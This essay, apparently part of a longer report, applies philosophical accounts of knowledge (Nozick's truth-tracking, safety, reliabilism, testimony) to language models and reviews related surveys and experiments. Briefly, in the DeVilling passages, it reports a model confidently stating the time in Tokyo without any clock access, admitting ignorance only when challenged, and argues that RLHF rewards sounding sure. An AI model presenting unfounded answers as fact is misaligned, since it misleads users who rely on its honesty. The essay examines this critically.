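A model depends on what other people wrote, whether it finds a fact on a web page or learned it in pretraining. Philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. Most human knowledge also comes from testimony. For example, few people who know that Paris is the capital of France have ever checked. Learning from others therefore doesn't by itself rule out knowledge. But a model might lack the right connection between the fact and its answer, which philosophers have tried to specify in several ways.

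### Four conditions for knowledge

The idea of truth-tracking comes from Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from the 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*. On this account, a person S knows a claim p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

Philosophers now call the third condition sensitivity and the fourth adherence. To see what sensitivity adds, suppose a woman has strong evidence that a colleague owns a Ford. He doesn't, but a stranger in their office does. Her belief that someone in the office owns a Ford is true and well supported. But she would have held it even if the stranger had owned no car, so she doesn't know it. Edmund Gettier used cases of this kind in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief can fail to be knowledge.

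Nozick illustrates adherence with an example from Gilbert Harman. Newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, and then every outlet in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and still believes the report. If he had heard them, he would have changed his mind like everyone else, so he doesn't know that the dictator is dead. A chatbot's correct answer can be in the same position, right only because nobody has contradicted it yet. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B gave up nearly all of its correct answers under pressure.

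Sensitivity and adherence concern only situations close to the actual one. If someone reading a book were not reading, she would be eating lunch or asleep, and would not believe she was reading. Psychologists could in principle keep her brain in a tank and give her the experience of reading, but that situation is too remote to affect whether her belief tracks the truth.

### Knowing a claim but not what follows from it

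This treatment of the tank leads to the standard objection. On Nozick's account, he knew that he was in Jerusalem, because he met all four conditions. He also knew that being in Jerusalem implied not being in a tank near Alpha Centauri. But he didn't know that he wasn't in the tank, because he would still have believed this if he had been in it, so his belief failed the sensitivity condition. The account therefore violates closure, the principle that if people know one thing, and know that it implies another, they also know the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* counts this as a significant problem for the account, because closure is so intuitive.

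Nozick accepts the result and argues that we should expect it. Sensitivity tests each claim in a different situation. If he had not been sitting in Jerusalem, he would have been standing up or in a nearby town and would have noticed, but if he had been in the tank, he would not have noticed. The first claim implies the second, but that doesn't determine what he would believe if either were false. A sceptic who says we can't know we are outside the tank, because we would believe it even if we were inside, assumes that knowledge must vary with the facts, but drops that assumption when using closure to conclude that we know almost nothing.

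A model may track a claim without tracking everything the claim implies. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" implies that we are not in a situation where the capital is Lyon and the training text falsely says Paris. A model might track the first claim, because writers would have written "Lyon" if Lyon had been the capital. It can't track the second, because if the text were consistently false in this way, the model would still answer "Paris" and would probably still call its sources accurate. Asking a model about the quality of its training text therefore can't replace an outside check.

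The reversal curse is a more basic failure. A model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name either doesn't hold the implied claim or can't retrieve it. A defence of sensitivity doesn't address this failure.

### Safety and reliability

The philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed a different condition, called safety, which requires that if S were to believe p, p would be true. Safety is the contrapositive of sensitivity, but the two aren't equivalent, because a conditional of this kind can be true when its contrapositive is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from David Lewis. "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone" can be true even if Boris would have gone without Olga, in which case "If Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone" is false.

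The woman who reads the right time from a stopped clock has an unsafe belief, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes earlier. The belief that one is not in a tank is safe as long as no situation close to the actual one involves a tank, so safety can preserve closure. Safety also applies to mathematics, where sensitivity is no test because a true sum could not have been false. Duncan Pritchard's version requires that the same method would not easily have led to a different, false belief. By that standard, a model that multiplies two numbers correctly but often gets similar multiplications wrong does not know the answer. Zalabardo (2016) objects that some beliefs that should not count as knowledge are safe but not sensitive.

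In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes the reliabilist view that a belief's justification depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. He describes a man called Nelson who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Nelson's belief could not have been false, but it is unjustified because a faulty process produced it. Goldman leaves open whether the believer must be able to state a justification, so his account doesn't automatically exclude a network that can't explain its answers. In the simplest reliabilist account of knowledge, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, S knows p if p is true, S believes it, and a reliable process formed the belief.

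Sensitivity and safety concern situations close to a particular belief, whereas this kind of reliability covers many uses of the same process. But one has to decide what the process is, which philosophers call the generality problem. When BERT-large names a capital city correctly, the process might be "completing statements about relations with exactly one answer", which it usually got right, or "completing statements drawn from Wikidata", which it usually got wrong. Whether the process looks fairly reliable therefore depends on which description is used, even though the network and its answer are the same.

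Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, discusses this problem and one about clairvoyance. If someone had reliable visions but no reason to trust them, many people would deny that the resulting beliefs were justified. The same objection would apply to a model that produced correct answers without any information about where they came from, however accurate it was.

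### From the world to the model's answer

A model's answer depends on a fact only if writers find out the fact and write it down, developers include the text in the training data, training stores the fact in the network's parameters, and the user's question retrieves it. The later steps can fail even when the text is accurate, as they did in the small GPT-2 models that could recite biographies but rarely answer questions about them. To apply the sensitivity condition, we suppose that the fact had been different and ask whether the change would have carried through every step to the model's answer.

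If Lyon had been the capital of France since 1900, atlases, news reports and encyclopedias would have recorded this, and a model trained on them would answer "Lyon". If France had moved its capital to Lyon last week, the model would still answer "Paris". Whether the model's actual answer, "Paris", tracks the truth depends on which of these situations is closer to ours. Philosophers usually keep history fixed when they evaluate such conditionals, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and this favours the recent change. But moving a capital overnight would take an upheaval, and there was no sign of one, so the longer-standing difference seems at least as natural to imagine. If the recent change were the right one to consider, anyone who learned the capital from an atlas would also fail to track the truth. The model's answer is also safe, provided the model gives it however the user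 phrases the question.

A widespread misconception breaks the link between the facts and what people write. Most people who write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis have never looked at the evidence, and would presumably write the same thing whatever it showed. A model that follows them gives an answer that doesn't depend on the facts, and when many writers make the same error, training tends to preserve it. The model could do better by following medical writers, whose statements depend on studies of people's joints.

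A model could also give the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose post-training has taught it to answer "no" to anything that sounds like a myth. It will correctly deny that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. This particular answer is safe, since human joints could not easily have been different. But it isn't sensitive, because the model would have answered "no" even if the claim had been true. This is the kind of belief Zalabardo has in mind, and Pritchard's version of safety may rule it out, because the same tendency would lead the model to reject surprising truths.

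The third case is an office that changes hands. In a hypothetical example, Ana Ruiz is prime minister in June, when a model's training text ends. She loses office in September and regains it in December. If the model is asked who the prime minister is, it answers "Ruiz" in both October and December. The first answer is wrong, and the second is right only by coincidence, because it would have been the same if she had not returned to office. However, the model can track the dated fact that Ruiz was prime minister in June, because the training text would have given another name if she had not been.

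| The model's claim | True? | If the claim were false, would the model stop making it? | Is the claim safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes, unless the change was very recent | Yes |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | No, it is false and the model makes it | No |
| Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis (learned from medical writing) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
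| The same denial (from a habit of rejecting myths) | Yes | No | Yes by Sosa's version, doubtful by Pritchard's |
| Ruiz is prime minister (asked in December) | Yes | No | No |

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives a more extreme example of an answer with no link to the present. When asked the time in Tokyo, a commercial model without access to a clock answered 3:47 pm. It didn't admit that it could not know the time until the user questioned it. This is a single transcript from an unnamed model, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Web search can restore the link by making the answer depend on recent text, but it can't ensure that the people who wrote that text checked their claims.

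### What testimony requires of the person who hears it

A woman who learns the capital of France from an encyclopedia relies on much the same chain of testimony as the model. If the editors had made a mistake, she would have repeated it. If she uses a printed copy from June to look up the prime minister in December, her answer is as much a matter of luck as the model's. If she knows the capital, then learning it secondhand is no reason to deny that the model knows it too.

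A human hearer and a model still receive testimony differently. Philosophers disagree about what the hearer must contribute to gain knowledge from it. On a view usually traced to David Hume, she needs evidence that her source is reliable, and that evidence must ultimately rest on something other than testimony. On a view usually traced to Thomas Reid, she may trust what people tell her unless she has reason to doubt it. Even Reid's view requires her to notice warning signs, such as an old publication date or a speaker with something to gain.

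A pretrained model can do some of this, as Pythia did in the alias experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. But Pythia judged sources only by whether they agreed with other text, and Hume's view requires checks that don't depend on testimony. The woman could travel to Paris, or at least compare what she read in other books with what she later saw. A model that has only read text can do neither. Its training text is also not all testimony. It includes novels, jokes and wrong exam answers, so the model has to infer which sentences their writers offered as fact, while the reader of an encyclopedia knows this before she opens it.

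In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) distinguishes reliably transmitting knowledge from having reflective knowledge, which requires understanding why a claim is true. Someone who has worked through the proof that transfinite numbers exist has reflective knowledge that they do, whereas someone who only takes mathematicians' word for it does not. In Hila's view, models reliably transmit knowledge that other people have justified, but have no reflective justification for it.

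This distinguishes a model from a mathematician more clearly than from a student. Hila accepts that nobody can work through the grounds for more than a fraction of what they believe, so engineers rely on equations and commuters rely on engineers. But Hila asks everyone to keep evaluating their sources and to understand the reasons for claims in their own field. If people ask models instead of learning those reasons, fewer of them will be able to correct shared knowledge. That worry seems sound, but it depends on models being reliable enough for people to stop checking. Models are much more reliable about capital cities than about the birthdays of obscure people, and they give both kinds of answer in the same tone.

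A user might even learn something from a model that knows nothing. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it accurately because it is on the syllabus. Her pupils can still gain knowledge of evolution from her. If this is right, it matters to a user whether the model's statements depend on the facts, and whether the model has beliefs or knowledge is a separate question.

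### Five definitions applied to a model

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy and worked out what each would require of a language model. They then asked 105 people to rate their agreement with each definition from 1 to 5. About half the respondents described themselves as philosophers and just over a third as computer scientists. In the table, scores of 1 or 2 count as disagreement and scores of 4 or 5 as agreement.

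| Definition | What a model needs in order to know p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model holds p and everything that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model holds it, and researchers can trace it to a training document or to sound reasoning | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
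| Knowledge as a basic concept | The model's store of knowledge contains p | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model holds it only because it aims at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | p is true, and holding it probably leads to other relevant truths | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The same model can have knowledge under one definition and lack it under another. Fierro and colleagues asked an instruction-trained Llama 3 8B whether platypuses are mammals, and it answered yes. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model lacked knowledge under the true-belief definition. They concluded that it had knowledge under the justified version, because it could explain which features make a platypus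 a mammal, and under the predictive version, because its beliefs about mammals are true of nearly all of them.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. "Mammals don't lay eggs" is a generalisation, like "birds fly", and people who say it aren't denying that there are exceptions. A fairer test would have asked whether any mammals lay eggs.

The idea of a store of knowledge is the hardest to apply. If the store is whatever the model outputs, the model knows everything it says, true or false. The store could instead be a distinct component that holds only knowledge, but according to Fierro and colleagues, nobody had found one. The virtue definition had majority support in both groups but is also hard to test. One test Fierro and colleagues suggest is to trace a claim to a training document and use a linear probe to check whether the model distinguishes reliable documents from unreliable ones.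 The alias experiment suggests this could fail, because a model may discount a source without keeping a record that a probe can find.

None of the five definitions is the tracking account, although Fierro and colleagues cite Nozick for justified true belief. Nozick uses the Ford example to show that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge, and he replaces justification with sensitivity and adherence. The omission matters because a lucky answer can satisfy some of the five definitions. Under the true-belief definition, a model that names Ruiz in December might well count as knowing that she is prime minister.

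The survey also asked directly whether language models know things. Only 11% of the philosophers said they do now, and 54% said they don't. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34% saying yes and 31% no. More people in both groups thought models could know things in principle (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). Few objected to the idea that something non-human can know things, though this question also covered animals.

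The groups were small, with only about 38 computer scientists, and the wording may have affected the answers. The survey questions omitted that the true-belief definition requires a model to hold everything that follows from a claim, so some respondents may have endorsed a much weaker standard. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" put people off the predictive definition. The results are better evidence of disagreement about the word "know" than of what experts think models can do.

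### Form without meaning, and indifference to truth

Some critics think that a model fails before the question of tracking arises. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, which they take to be a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands and learns the statistical patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. But when the other is attacked by a bear and asks for help making a weapon, the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. If this is right, a model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't hold any claim about Paris, so it fails the second of the four conditions.

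The argument applies to learning from text alone, and many current models also learn from images or from the results of their own actions. Even for text, one can reply that people today refer to Socrates without having met him, because the name reached them through a chain of speakers going back to him. But people who use the name have met other human beings, so they have some experience to connect it to. It is still disputed whether text alone can supply a substitute for that experience. The practical prediction is weaker than it once seemed, since models trained mostly on text can now give sensible advice about many situations they have never encountered.

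Another objection is that language models produce bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced without concern for the truth. Lying, unlike bullshit, requires the speaker to have a view about what is true. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that the term fits the models' output because developers designed them to produce text that looks like human writing, not to convey the truth.

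This is a fair description of pretraining, but a system can track the truth while being indifferent to it. A thermometer does so because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. When the training text varies with the facts, a model that imitates it can too. The charge of indifference applies better to cases where imitating the text means repeating falsehoods, such as popular myths.

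DeVilling makes a related argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards the responses people prefer. Raters like complete and confident answers, so the model learns to sound as if it knows. DeVilling adds that good calibration would not solve this. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 right. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if it states every answer as plain fact, users get no warning about the 15 wrong ones. This matters for testimony because hesitation is one of the signs people use to decide whom to trust.

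But DeVilling goes too far in claiming that truth has no influence on the reward. Raters can recognise some errors, and developers also reward models for answers they can check. Post-training also cannot be the only source of confident falsehoods, since the theorem of Kalai and colleagues is about base models.

### Whether what a model says matches what it believes

Other philosophers think the question of belief is open and partly empirical. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for treating an internal state of a model as a belief. The state should be accurate, cohere with related states, work the same way across subjects, and be used by the model to produce its output. These are matters of degree, so a model could have something close to beliefs about cities but not about medicine. The truth directions that researchers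 have found partly meet these standards. They are often accurate and can influence a model's output, but they transfer unevenly between subjects.

Even if a model has beliefs, its statements might not express them. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true together. It sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this connection.

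Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 open models from three families were asked whether 200 sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" made sense coming from a character called Robin. The models generally rated these sentences as less sensible than ordinary ones but more sensible than contradictions, as people do. The exception was Haiku when it reasoned before answering.

The models responded to context as well as wording. When Robin was reading the first half of the sentence aloud from a worksheet in class, she was not asserting it, so the absurdity should disappear. In this setting, acceptance of the sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models with reasoning and 40 points for models without it. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

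Zheng and colleagues then asked what Robin would be likely to say in 12 situations. In one, engineers have shown that a glass walkway is safe, but she still believes it isn't. Nearly all the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe. Most of them therefore assumed that people assert what they believe, even against their evidence. The researchers also reversed the question, asking which situations could have led Robin to say "It is safe, but I don't believe that it is". A model that answered from its own assumptions about speakers should have named only situations in which it had predicted that she would say this, but most of the models also named others. When they reasoned first, they accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they had previously ruled out, depending on the model family. In their reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the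 time.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so the mismatch between the two sets of judgements is better evidence for this conclusion than the mentions of Moore. The strongest models might do better.

All of these questions were about Robin, so they test the models' judgments about what an assertion commits a person to, not whether the models' own assertions match anything they believe. Chen and colleagues came closer to testing that. They found that Flan-T5 usually rejected false claims when answering yes or no, but seldom did in the sentences it wrote. If its yes-or-no answers show what it believes, it often asserted things it did not believe, which is the conflict in Moore's sentence spread over two replies.
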